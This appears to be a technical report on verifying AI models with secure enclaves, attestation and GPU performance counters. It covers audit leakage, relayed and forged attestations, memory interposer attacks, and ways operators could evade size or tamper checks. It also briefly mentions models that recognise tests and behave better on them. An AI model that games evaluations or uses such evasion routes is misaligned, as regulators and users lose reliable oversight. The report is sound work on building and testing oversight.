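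Before the audit, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data, which the developer does not see. The enclave runs the code in a closed-off environment called a sandbox, and the code returns a single combined score. A dishonest auditor could write code that always fails a certain company's model, or that encodes some of the model's weights in the score. The regulator's review is the main defence against both, so the developer has to trust the regulator. The developer could also submit a model trained to recognise tests and behave well on them.

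The published protocol also appears to contain a mistake. According to the text, the signature covers the score, but in the pseudocode the enclave signs only the fingerprints of the model and the test, and publishes the score separately. In a system built from the pseudocode, someone could attach a false score to a genuine attestation. Including the score in the signed data fixes this.

In the **inference** step, a new enclave downloads the audit record from a transparency log and includes it in its own attestation. The developer then loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's fingerprint doesn't match the audit record. A user who receives a dangerous answer from a model with a good score can take the signed answer to the regulator and prove that nobody has edited it, which a WhatsApp user can't do with a transparency report. A dishonest user could still try to copy the model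 by sending it many prompts. Attestable Audits leaves this problem open.

### The Llama prototype

The prototype ran on CPUs only, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The model was the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: a multiple-choice exam (MMLU), a set of news articles to summarise (XSum) and a collection of real chatbot prompts, some of them attempts to provoke harmful answers (ToxicChat). They then repeated the tests without an enclave.

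| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | No enclave, L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Exam accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity to reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10% but roughly doubled the cost, because Amazon's enclaves needed a larger machine to provide the same four cores. Most of the extra cost came from using CPUs instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure matches the CPU without an enclave. At their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

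"Attestable Audits" gives no total running time. Copying the model into the enclave took up to two minutes. The median summary was 38 tokens long, so writing 500 of them at the enclave's 1.84 tokens per second would take nearly three hours, compared with about a minute and a half on the GPU.

The loss of accuracy came mainly from the compressed model and its shorter context, since the same model scored about as badly outside the enclave. With 500 questions, differences of a few points between the CPU runs could easily be chance. Some of the loss came from answer formatting, and excluding answers the marking code couldn't read raised the enclave's exam score to 57.4%. Without that exclusion, a regulator with a pass mark of 55% would have failed the compressed model and passed the original.

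Amazon both makes this enclave and runs the machines, so the developer and the auditor must trust it in both roles. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, which would let each verifier decide which attestation to believe. But every extra platform also receives the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any platform could expose both.

### Moving the audit to GPUs

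Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU enclave to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. GPU enclaves were already available. In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a trial on NVIDIA's H100 with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, which it describes in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took less than two hours, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the data.

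Later measurements were well below a factor of five. Schambach and colleagues ran the same size of Llama 3.1 on a confidential H200 and found a throughput overhead of 35 to 63%, which shrank as the server handled more requests at once. Attesting the CPU and GPU together took about 1.2 seconds.

In August 2026, Google announced the first such test of a commercial model on secret questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a confidential H100 in Google's cloud. The questions came from a reserve that the benchmark group MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

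Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the full design in several ways. AVERI agreed to proceed without inspecting all of Google's code for running the model, because some of it was proprietary. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and obtain the same fingerprint. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its own service signed and checked the attestation. AVERI therefore had good protection against an accidental leak of its questions, but much less against a determined effort by Google to obtain them.

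The enclave released the model's answers as well as a score, and AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them by hand. This let people mark answers that a program might misjudge. It exposed little that Google keeps private, since any paying customer can collect answers from Gemini.

Some auditors also want to examine the model's internal activity. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report a trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on their company's enclave service. The trial ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s. Confidential mode added about 7% to the running time of ordinary requests and 33% when the auditor's software copied out the internal activity. That software prevents the server from sending the GPU its commands as one recorded package, so each command incurs the encryption delay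 that Asad and Grunseid measured.

Speed is no longer the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort.

### How much a result gives away

The number of possible results limits how much one result can reveal. If the enclave can release *N* different results, one release carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information.

| What the enclave releases | Possible results | Most it can carry |
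|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| A score rounded to the nearest 10% | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| The number of correct answers out of 1,000 | 1,001 | 10 bits |
| A separate yes or no for each of 1,000 questions | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |

An honest test usually reveals much less than the ceiling. If everyone is already 99% sure that a model will pass a question, the result carries 0.08 bits on average. A dishonest auditor can reach the ceiling by choosing each question to split the remaining possibilities in half. Twenty such questions can identify one value among a million. Because the test code runs beside the weights, the auditor could directly ask whether a particular bit of a particular weight is 1.

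The prototype's compressed weights take up about 32 billion bits, so stealing them would take some 32 million audits of 1,000 questions each. But the thousand bits from a single audit can hold a typical 256-bit encryption key, or about 125 characters of a developer's hidden instructions to the model. Internal activity contains far more data, since one layer of this Llama model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at 16-bit precision. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled way to release such data, but the component that would expose the signals to auditors is still only a design.

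#### Limits on queries

A thousand pass-or-fail audits can reveal as much as one audit with a thousand separate answers, so a limit on disclosure has to cover the total across all runs, including runs by auditors who might pool their results. *Auditor in a box*, a proposal with a working demonstration, uses fixed code to limit each run's output to a single bit. It also records rejected queries and appeals in a public ledger, where repeated probing would be visible. The enclave has to keep its running total somewhere the host cannot roll back. Das (2026), in *Beyond Attestation*, points out that an attacker could otherwise reset the count by restoring an old copy of the virtual machine.

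Limits also protect the auditor. Trask and colleagues mention a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best. A developer with unlimited attempts at a secret test could do the same without seeing the questions.

#### Rounding and timing

Rounding the score reduces what one run reveals, but an auditor who can change the pass mark can still work out the exact score over repeated runs. Ten pass-or-fail runs with different pass marks are enough to recover a score out of 1,000, so both parties should agree on a fixed pass mark in advance.

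The timing of a result can carry information too. If test code can choose which second within an hour it finishes, the timing can carry almost 12 bits on top of the one-bit answer. The enclave should therefore release results at a set time and treat a crash as a fail.

#### Approved test code

Letting the developer read the test code could stop malicious code, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that this can give away the test, and criticises earlier proposals for protecting only the developer. Trask and colleagues describe a compromise in which each side may hide parts of its code, and the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

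This blocks other ways for data to leave the enclave, but data can still leave through the score. Hidden code can disguise weights as a score using ordinary arithmetic, which any useful list has to allow. A small, public piece of code that releases only "pass" or "fail" gives a firmer guarantee against leaks, because it limits the output whatever the hidden code does. It doesn't verify that the result is honest, so someone both sides trust still has to read the test.

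### From the audited model to the deployed one

The model's fingerprint in the audit record links the test to later requests. The inference enclave runs only the model with that fingerprint, and the user's device connects only to enclaves that enforce this rule. Most of the components for doing this on GPUs already exist. *OpenPcc* (2026) combines attestation of an Intel CPU and an H100 with a verifiable log of the server's software, adding a few percent of overhead per request. This ties a request to known software, and adding the model's fingerprint and audit record would also tie the request to a test result.

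The link can break in several places:

- **Compression.** The protocol lets a developer audit the compressed model and deploy the full one. The user then has proof that the two are related, but the score belongs to the other model.
- **Everything around the model.** Hidden instructions, safety filters, tools and settings all affect the answers, and a fingerprint of the weights covers none of them. In WhatsApp's service, Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes configuration files that loaded after the measurement and could have brought in malicious code.
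- **Updates.** Retraining changes the fingerprint, so each new version needs a new audit. A developer that updates often has to pay for frequent tests or serve an older model.
- **Other servers.** An attestation shows which model runs in one enclave. The developer can run a different model elsewhere for customers who never check. *Auditor in a box* suggests that auditors return regularly to confirm that the approved checks are still connected to the live system.

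Even a perfect link guarantees only that the weights are identical. Leading models can often tell a test from real use, and *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) warns that some adjust their behaviour to look safer or less capable. Keeping the questions secret stops a model from memorising them, but the model can still recognise the style of a test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for such behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to address this. The enclave would then have to release far more than one bit, or the auditor would have to run more of the analysis inside it.

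Anyone who could forge an attestation could also give any model any score.

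## Relayed and forged attestation: when the proof misleads

An attestation can pass every check and still mislead the person relying on it. An attacker may relay a genuine report from one machine while receiving the user's data on another, or may steal a signing key and forge reports. Researchers demonstrated key theft on Intel processors in 2025 and showed in 2026 that several systems for attesting an encrypted connection were vulnerable to relayed reports.

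### Tying a report to a connection

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A connection starts with a *handshake*, in which the client and server agree on secret keys and the server signs the exchange to prove its identity. In *attested TLS*, the server also sends an attestation report, usually inside its certificate.

The hardware signs the report without any information about the connection, so the guest's software has to link the two. The software writes a value into a free field of the report, and the hardware signs that field with everything else. The client then checks the value against its own connection.

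A common choice is a public key that the enclave has just generated. In TLS, the matching private key signs the handshake. An attacker who obtains a copy of the private key can sign their own handshake, show the client the enclave's genuine report, and read everything the client sends.

### Seven ways to make the link

The main study of this problem, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, is *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026). It tested seven candidate values with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. All seven allowed a *relay attack*, in which the client accepts one machine's report while connected to another. A later document for standards bodies, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), updates the list of systems that use each value.

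| Value in the report | Systems that used it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, before an update |
| A separate attestation nonce | None named |
| A value computed from the client's opening message | None named |
| The server's public key | None named |
| Attestation nonce and opening-message value | None named |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, an industry prototype, Meta's updated design |
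| All three of these | An early draft of an internet standard |

A nonce alone does not prove that the verifier is communicating directly with a genuine enclave. An attacker in the middle can forward the nonce to a genuine enclave and return its answer.

Adding the public key stops this simple version only while the private key stays secret. The private key could leak through a bug in the guest's code or from an outside system that supplied it to the enclave. Weak random numbers could also make it guessable. Sardar and colleagues point to a fault in some AMD Zen 5 processors that could make them return poorly random numbers while signalling success, though they don't claim that it affected any attested TLS system.

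The deeper problem is that the server sends its report before the handshake is complete. The keys that will encrypt the user's data depend on a record of the handshake that includes the report, so the report can't contain a value derived from those keys. Sardar and colleagues propose changing the server's signature to tie the report to the keys that protect the handshake messages. To tie it to the keys that encrypt the user's data, they recommend attesting after the handshake.

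ProVerif finds flaws in a protocol's logic but doesn't measure how hard they are to exploit. The team has not released its exploit code and took no data from real systems. For designs that include the public key, the practical risk depends mostly on how easily someone can steal the private key.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the repairs

*CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, covers one product, Cocos AI, which lets several parties compute on shared data inside confidential virtual machines. It lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both AMD and Intel processors. An attacker must first extract the temporary TLS key, for example through physical access or a processor side channel, and can then impersonate the service and receive data meant only for the enclave. The flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, and no patch existed when the record appeared in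 March 2026.

In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina had already acknowledged that their design relied entirely on the enclave keeping one key secret. They also pointed out that an attacker would first have to break the enclave's memory protection.

In version 0.9.0, the server completes the handshake before it requests a report, as Oina and Miladinovic explain in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*. The report includes a value that both ends derive from the session's secrets, so a report made for another connection doesn't match. But in August Cocos AI published two more critical advisories. One concerned a client that could accept AMD reports with the linking field empty, which defeats any link, however well designed.

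Privasys published advisories in September and moved to attestation after the handshake. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its prototype in July. Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July, but Sardar and colleagues still considered its product and Meta's vulnerable in September. Meta's update does make an attack harder, because it now requires a stolen key. The Trail of Bits review of Private Processing had missed the problem, and Miladinovic and colleagues note that its reviewers did not use formal methods such as ProVerif.

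The September document lists 14 published entries for attested TLS, but they cover fewer than 14 separate flaws. For instance, the American and European databases each have an entry for the same Cocos AI problem, and five more entries cover one fault across Privasys's products.

Some press coverage also went beyond the research. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) connects the finding to doubts at Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, about whether the technology can deliver digital sovereignty. The BSI statement that Sardar and colleagues reproduce concerns dependence on outside services such as key management, not relay attacks. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, objects in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol and left the hardware and remote attestation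 intact, which is a fair description of the relay work.

#### The standards dispute

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, has set up a working group called SEAT to standardise attested connections. Sardar (2026) describes it as the organisation's first with formal analysis in its charter. One vulnerable draft was withdrawn by its authors in July. Another draft builds on it, keeping the report in the handshake and adding further attestation afterwards. Sardar and colleagues argue that the later check makes the earlier one unnecessary, especially since most services need to repeat attestation anyway. Sardar has a stake in the outcome as an author of a draft that attests after the handshake.

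If attestation happens later, the client could send data before it has checked the server. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, describe a tool called TLSLatch that prevents this by holding back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. It verifies that the server's half of the key exchange came from inside the protected machine, and it works without changes to the application or its TLS software.

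### The right software on the wrong machine

An ordinary TLS certificate identifies whose server the client has reached, but some attested designs replace it with a report on the server's hardware and software. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) shows that an attacker can then divert the client to a different server. A second machine running identical software produces an equally acceptable report, which may not reveal that the machine belongs to someone else.

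Whether this matters is debatable. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that the second machine is also a genuine enclave, so the user's data stays protected unless the attacker can physically tamper with that machine. An attacker who owns the machine can do so, and the equipment needed has become cheap.

### Physical attacks on server memory

An attacker with physical access to a server can fit an *interposer*, a small board between a memory module and its slot, and record the encrypted traffic. Repeated values are recognisable in that traffic, as they were to the host on the AMD machines in the *SNPeek* tests, and the attacker can sometimes use them to work out a secret. AMD's Zen 5 processors hide the encrypted data from the host's software, but an interposer can still record it.

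In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built an interposer setup for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An earlier estimate put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000. The researchers had physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a dishonest operator would already have.

TEE.fail works on current DDR5 memory. Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had already broken Intel's SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with older DDR4 memory, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). WireTap records memory traffic, as TEE.fail does, while Battering RAM makes different addresses point to the same memory location. TEE.fail affected the three main chipmakers in different ways.

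| Chipmaker | What the researchers did | What was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Extracted an attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated fully trusted | Any SGX or TDX report could be a forgery |
| AMD | Extracted a signing key from a program inside an SEV-SNP guest | The program's own secrets; the key was not AMD's attestation key |
| NVIDIA | Presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own | Jobs passed GPU attestation while running with no protection |

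The researchers achieved the NVIDIA result without an NVIDIA key. A GPU report shows that a certain GPU is in confidential mode, but the verifier relies on the CPU's enclave to confirm that this GPU is doing the work. With a forged Intel report, the researchers could pass off a GPU in another machine as the one doing the work. They demonstrated this on two applications, including a chat interface for a language model.

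Protecting the attestation key would not be enough. In another test, Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key directly from an enclave on the Secret Network, a blockchain system, without compromising Intel's attestation. With that key they obtained the master key shared by the whole network, which gave them access to everyone's confidential data.

#### The chipmakers' position

Intel replied that such physical attacks remain out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update could not fix the memory encryption on current processors. A proper fix needs new chips and may be expensive. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel moved to the weaker encryption to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

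The chipmakers' position makes sense for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data center and mainly fears hackers. It is much less helpful to customers who chose confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator. Chuang and colleagues found this problem in blockchain networks that let anyone add a server from any location, as long as its attestation passes. A regulator checking an AI company's own data center would face a similar one, because the company controls the building.

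### What happens to monitoring

Suppose a regulator asks an AI company to run a small program in each server's enclave. Every hour, the program signs a statement such as "inference only, 40% utilization". In a relay attack, the statement could be true of a compliant server while the regulator believes it describes another server, which is running forbidden training. With a stolen attestation key, the company could write the statements itself, without any compliant server, and attach a forged report for a monitoring program that never ran.

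Requiring more frequent statements would not help, since a forger who has the key can sign as many as the regulator requires. A fresh nonce proves only that someone with the key answered recently. A stolen key also casts doubt on old records. If the regulator learns in June that a key was stolen but can't tell when, the statements from January may also be false.

A regulator can catch a relay more easily if each report identifies the chip that produced it. If 100 supposed servers all return reports from the same processor, the regulator can see the repetition. This check would not expose a company that kept a separate compliant machine for every noncompliant one, but doubling the hardware would be expensive.

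### Remedies

#### Proof of ownership and location

Most of the new proposals start from a list of trusted chips. In TEE Anchor, the organisation that manages a server signs a certificate for the CPU's unique identifier. The verifier runs the normal attestation, then checks that the identifier in the report matches the one in the certificate, which adds about 5 milliseconds. This still helps against an attacker with a stolen key, because the chipmaker's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. An attacker who compromises their own machine can forge reports, but only for a chip that isn't on the list.

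Intel's version lets any owner vouch for its machines but covers only Intel processors. AMD's version gives registered cloud providers a separate signing key. Another proposal, DCEA, relies on a TPM, a security component separate from the enclave. This adds roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds for each signed statement and gives attackers another component to target.

These schemes mostly establish who has vouched for a machine, and the verifier infers from this that the machine is in a safe place. Sakurai assumes that no attacker can physically reach the organisation's own machines. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts a large cloud provider, but not for a regulator who suspects the owner, because the owner's physical access is then the main threat. The Proof of Cloud Alliance is more independent. Several organisations keep a joint register of chips and their locations, members may visit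 a machine to confirm where it is, and adding an entry requires a majority vote. This is slower and costs more, but it prevents an owner from approving its own machines alone.

A chip list protects less against relay attacks, because the relayed report can come from a listed machine. Sakurai argues that the list still helps, assuming that only a physical attack could leak the private key. Sardar and colleagues don't accept that assumption, since bugs and weak random numbers can leak keys too. A cautious verifier would want both the chip list and a report tied to the live connection.

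#### Guards, seals and revocation

Guards and locked cages make it harder to install an interposer, but the operator usually employs the guards. Tamper-evident seals can help if an outside inspector applies and checks them. The seal has to show whether anyone has opened the server since the last visit. Checking for an interposer is not enough, because an attacker can copy a key, remove the interposer and keep using the key. The Proof of Cloud Alliance includes tamper-evident radio tags among its methods.

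The chipmaker can revoke a stolen key once someone discovers the theft, but this may take time. TEE Anchor lets the owner withdraw its own certificate sooner, and checking the revocation list adds less than a millisecond. Discovering the theft is harder. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine with a fully trusted status, so checking the status would not have revealed the theft. An owner who stole the key would have no reason to report it, so an outside party should also be able to revoke a machine's approval.

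#### Evidence from independent sources

A second attestation is useful only if it doesn't depend on the first. The CPU and GPU reports in the NVIDIA test came from two companies, yet forging one was enough to misuse the other. Apple requires two independent vendors for its Google Cloud servers, which should offer better protection if each vendor's hardware can attest to the same machine by itself.

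Measurements from outside the server don't rely on its keys, so a stolen attestation key would not change them. If a signed statement describes an idle machine while a meter on the power cable shows several kilowatts, the regulator has good reason to inspect the machine. The meter can't identify the model, though, and the regulator has to protect the meter from tampering as well.

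## Wave, ShadowScope and Penrose: performance counters as evidence

Performance counters record the amount and kind of work a GPU does, but not the values it works with. Multiplying 3 by 7 and multiplying 5 by 2 each add one to the same counter. A customer or regulator could therefore use the counts to check what a GPU is computing without seeing prompts or weights.

Three research systems depend on performance counters. Wave uses them to check how large a model is, ShadowScope to check whether an attacker has tampered with a GPU program, and Penrose to collect usage profiles for chip designers. Confidential mode switches these counters off to prevent spying, so none of the three systems would work on a confidential GPU without changes.

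### Wave: a model's size from two counts

Customers of an AI service pay for a particular model but see only the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. A customer might therefore want proof that the model is at least a certain size, while a regulator might want proof that it is no larger than a certain size. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), presented at the computer architecture conference ASPLOS, describes a way to check both claims.

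Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. Each multiplication usually runs as a separate *kernel*, a small program that the CPU sends to the GPU. Take a layer that turns 1,024 input numbers into 4,096 output numbers, on a server producing the next token for a batch of four requests. Its table has 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 weights. For each request, the GPU uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition:

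operations = 2 × 4 × 1,024 × 4,096 = 33,554,432

If each weight takes up two bytes, the GPU also has to load:

bytes of weights = 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 = 8,388,608

The batch size is missing from the second line because the GPU can load a weight once and use it for all four requests.

An observer who has only the two totals can halve the byte count to get the number of weights, and divide operations by bytes to get the batch size, 4. The totals aren't enough to determine the table's shape, since a 2,048 by 2,048 table has exactly as many weights, but another layer can provide the missing width. In a simple design, one of the model's attention layers has a square weight table. If that layer loads 2,097,152 bytes, it has 1,048,576 weights, and the square root gives a width of 1,024. The first table must then measure 1,024 by 4,096.

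The number of times this pattern repeats for each token gives the number of blocks in the model. A block with four of the square tables and two of the larger ones has 12,582,912 weights. A model with 24 such blocks has about 302 million weights, plus those in its vocabulary table.

Real readings also include the layer's inputs and outputs, which add about half a percent to the traffic in this example, and the GPU may load some weights more than once. The number format matters more, because a model that stores each weight in one byte instead of two loads half as many bytes. An observer who assumed two bytes would mistake it for a model half the size with twice the batch size, so the observer needs to know the format or the batch size from another source.

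### How well the size check works

The paper's code, available on GitHub as sept-usc's *Wave*, searches for a model that would break the claimed limit and still produce the observed counts. If it finds one, the claim fails. The tests covered several sizes of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on NVIDIA's H100 and two of its consumer cards, the RTX 4090 and 5080. For the minimum-size check, each model generated two tokens, and the program used the counts from the second.

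The tests set each limit 25% below or above the model's true size. For a model with 8 billion weights, they would look like this:

| Claim | True? | Correct result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 6 billion | Yes | No smaller model fits the counts | False alarm |
| At least 10 billion | No | A smaller model fits | Missed violation |
| At most 10 billion | Yes | No larger model fits | False alarm |
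| At most 6 billion | No | A larger model fits | Missed violation |

The project page defines these errors but does not state how often they occurred. The 25% margins should be narrow enough to detect a provider replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one, but it is unclear whether Wave could detect a model 10% smaller than promised.

An operator might evade a maximum by splitting a large layer into smaller ones. The example layer could run as four kernels with tables of 1,024 by 1,024, each of which looks like part of a smaller model. The total operations and bytes stay the same, so a checker has to consider whether several kernels belong together. The published data for this attack covers 14 cases at the example's dimensions: one with no splitting, three with every layer split, and ten with one to five layers split at random. This is a small sample, since an operator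 could split layers in many other ways.

Evading a minimum is easier but may not be worthwhile. A provider could run a small model and add pointless multiplications until the counts matched those of a large one, but it would then pay for most of the computing it had hoped to save. An operator could evade a maximum by moving part of the model to an unmonitored GPU.

Wave's counts contain no text, and two prompts of the same length should produce nearly the same counts. They do show how many requests the server handles together and how long the answers are. Some models use different weights for different tokens, so their counts might also indicate what the text is about.

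The model's owner gives away more, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the order and layout of a model's operations as essentially its architecture, which companies often keep secret. A customer checking a model's size needs only a yes or no, so ideally the detailed counts would not leave the program that does the check.

### What Wave costs to run

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) describe Wave differently in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They write that it uses 24 counters to separate families of inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy, at an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300%.

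Wave's description of the task doesn't match the released code, in which the accuracy tests all concern minimum and maximum sizes. The 87 to 93% accuracy is therefore not a reliable guide to how well Wave checks size.

The overhead figure is more believable. It means a job takes 13 to 54 times as long as usual. Wave uses NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, a tool for diagnosing slow kernels. The GPU can't record every counter at once, so the tool often runs a kernel several times, reading different counters each time. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown from comprehensive profiling at 2 to 10 times, still far too much for a live service. The Wave team's test compares normal runs with runs that collect either a single timing reading or the full set of counters. sept-usc supplies the results as data files for each GPU, with no summary figure on the page.

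The overhead applies only while the profiler is running. If a verifier profiled one token in every 10,000 and that token took 54 times as long, the average slowdown would be about 0.5%. The harder problem is that an operator who notices the profiler starting could switch to the promised model for that token and switch back afterwards.

### ShadowScope: comparing a program with its good runs

A model of the right size can still be running altered code. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) checks for such changes by comparing a program's counter readings with those recorded during known-good runs.

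ShadowScope divides a run into *segments*, usually one for each kernel, and checks each segment separately. If it compared the whole program with a single recording, a delay in one step caused by another job on the GPU would put everything after it out of alignment.

*Markers* show where a segment begins and ends. Before and after each kernel, the program runs a tiny extra kernel that performs an atomic compare-and-swap, a memory operation that ordinary GPU programs rarely use, so a jump in its counter stands out. A marker can also carry details such as the input size, which the checker uses to choose the right recording.

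For two of the four attacks it tested, ShadowScope counts instructions, memory reads, memory writes and marker operations. It treats a stretch of readings as a match if its correlation with the recording is above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row. For example, CifarNet, a small image-recognition network, normally runs eight kernels. When an attacker made the GPU skip the second kernel, the markers showed a gap in the sequence and the later readings no longer matched.

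The tests used a Tesla V100, an older data center GPU, and a GeForce RTX 4060, a consumer card. For each program, Almusaddar and colleagues recorded 100 reference runs, 100 further normal runs and 100 runs under attack.

| Attack | GPU | Attacks detected, average | False alarms, average | Most false alarms for one program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a program to the attacker's code | V100 | 96% | 9% | 25% |
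| Skipping layers of a neural network | V100 | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Hammering memory to flip stored bits | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% | 12% |
| Blocking memory to slow other programs | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% | 12% |

The false alarms are a bigger obstacle than the missed attacks. ShadowScope is meant to stop a program that fails the check, and a commercial service couldn't accept losing 4 of every 100 legitimate jobs. Most of the false alarms came from short kernels. The program with 25% false alarms ran kernels so short that the GPU supplied fewer than 20 readings for each, too few for a reliable comparison.

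Other programs running on the GPU also disturb the readings. In a separate test with the AlexNet image network, a similarity score fell from 0.982 when the network ran alone to 0.897 when simple addition programs ran beside it. Almusaddar and colleagues warn that this could cause more false alarms. The neural networks they tested all recognise images and are small by current standards. A language model server would be harder to check because its batch and prompt sizes keep changing, and each combination might need its own recording.

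ShadowScope assumes that the attacker is an outsider who exploits a bug or runs a hostile program on the same GPU, and that the counters and the software that collects them can be trusted. But a dishonest operator controls that software and could replay the readings from a good run. A regulator would also have to supervise the original recordings, since an operator could record a forbidden program and label it as approved.

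The markers send information through the counters by design, and a malicious program could leak secrets the same way, much as it could through Apple's approved log fields. Raw counts are therefore unsafe to release from an enclave unless someone has checked the program that produces them.

#### Moving the check onto the chip

Almusaddar and colleagues also propose a hardware version, ShadowScope+, that would do the comparison inside the GPU. Each processing unit would collect its own counts for a short period and send them to a new component, the *validator*. The validator would add them up, compare the totals with the recorded values, and stop the kernel if the difference were too large. It would then notify the CPU through the GPU driver.

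This design would take readings more often and wouldn't need the CPU to collect them. Almusaddar and colleagues report an average overhead of 4.6%. They tested it against altered kernels and skipped layers, a narrower range of attacks than they used for the software version. Existing GPUs have the counters but not the validator, so a chipmaker would have to build the validator into a new generation.

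### Penrose: profiles from many GPUs

Chip designers want to know how people use GPUs, but the companies that run the largest models rarely share that information. Penrose collects counter readings from users who opt in, and is designed to keep anyone from learning what a particular user ran.

1. **Sampling.** The user's machine reads the counters for about one kernel in 10,000. It changes the starting point at random every ten minutes, so that it doesn't keep sampling the same kernels.
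2. **Local totals.** After 10,000 samples from an application, the machine summarises them in a histogram. This shows, for example, how often memory traffic fell into each of 128 ranges.
3. **Encryption.** The machine encrypts the histogram with the chip designer's public key and sends it through Tor, a network that hides the sender's internet address. It uses a new route each time, so the receiving server can't link one user's reports by their route.
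4. **Addition.** An aggregation server, which a separate organisation runs, adds the encrypted histograms together without decrypting them.
5. **Decryption.** Once a day, the chip designer receives the encrypted totals and decrypts them.

The addition relies on a method called Paillier encryption. It encrypts a count *c* as

Enc(*c*) = *g*^*c* × *r*^*n* mod *n*²

where *g* and *n* belong to the public key and *r* is a fresh random number. Multiplying two encrypted counts adds the exponents of *g*, so the result is an encryption of their sum:

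Enc(*c*₁) × Enc(*c*₂) mod *n*² = Enc(*c*₁ + *c*₂)

If three users have counts of 12, 30 and 8 in the same range, the aggregation server receives three encrypted numbers and multiplies them. The chip designer decrypts the product and gets the total, 50, but can't tell how much each user contributed.

#### Sampling, accuracy and cost

Taking so few samples works because many people run the same applications. If each run samples one kernel in *N* from a random starting point, the chance that *u* runs capture a given kernel at least once is

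1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*u*

If one kernel in 10,000 is sampled, it takes about 46,000 runs to have a 99% chance of sampling a given kernel at least once. A popular application can reach that number quickly, but a rare one may never reach it. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs running up to 2,000 applications, McDougall and colleagues reached over 99% coverage within a day.

They also measured the slowdown on real A100 GPUs with 154 AI programs. Sampling one kernel in 10,000 slowed the programs by 0.045% on average, although some short programs slowed by up to 7%. Sampling one in 1,000 raised the average slowdown to 7.55%. Across 32 GPUs, the sampled histograms of memory traffic differed from complete ones by an average of 1.12%.

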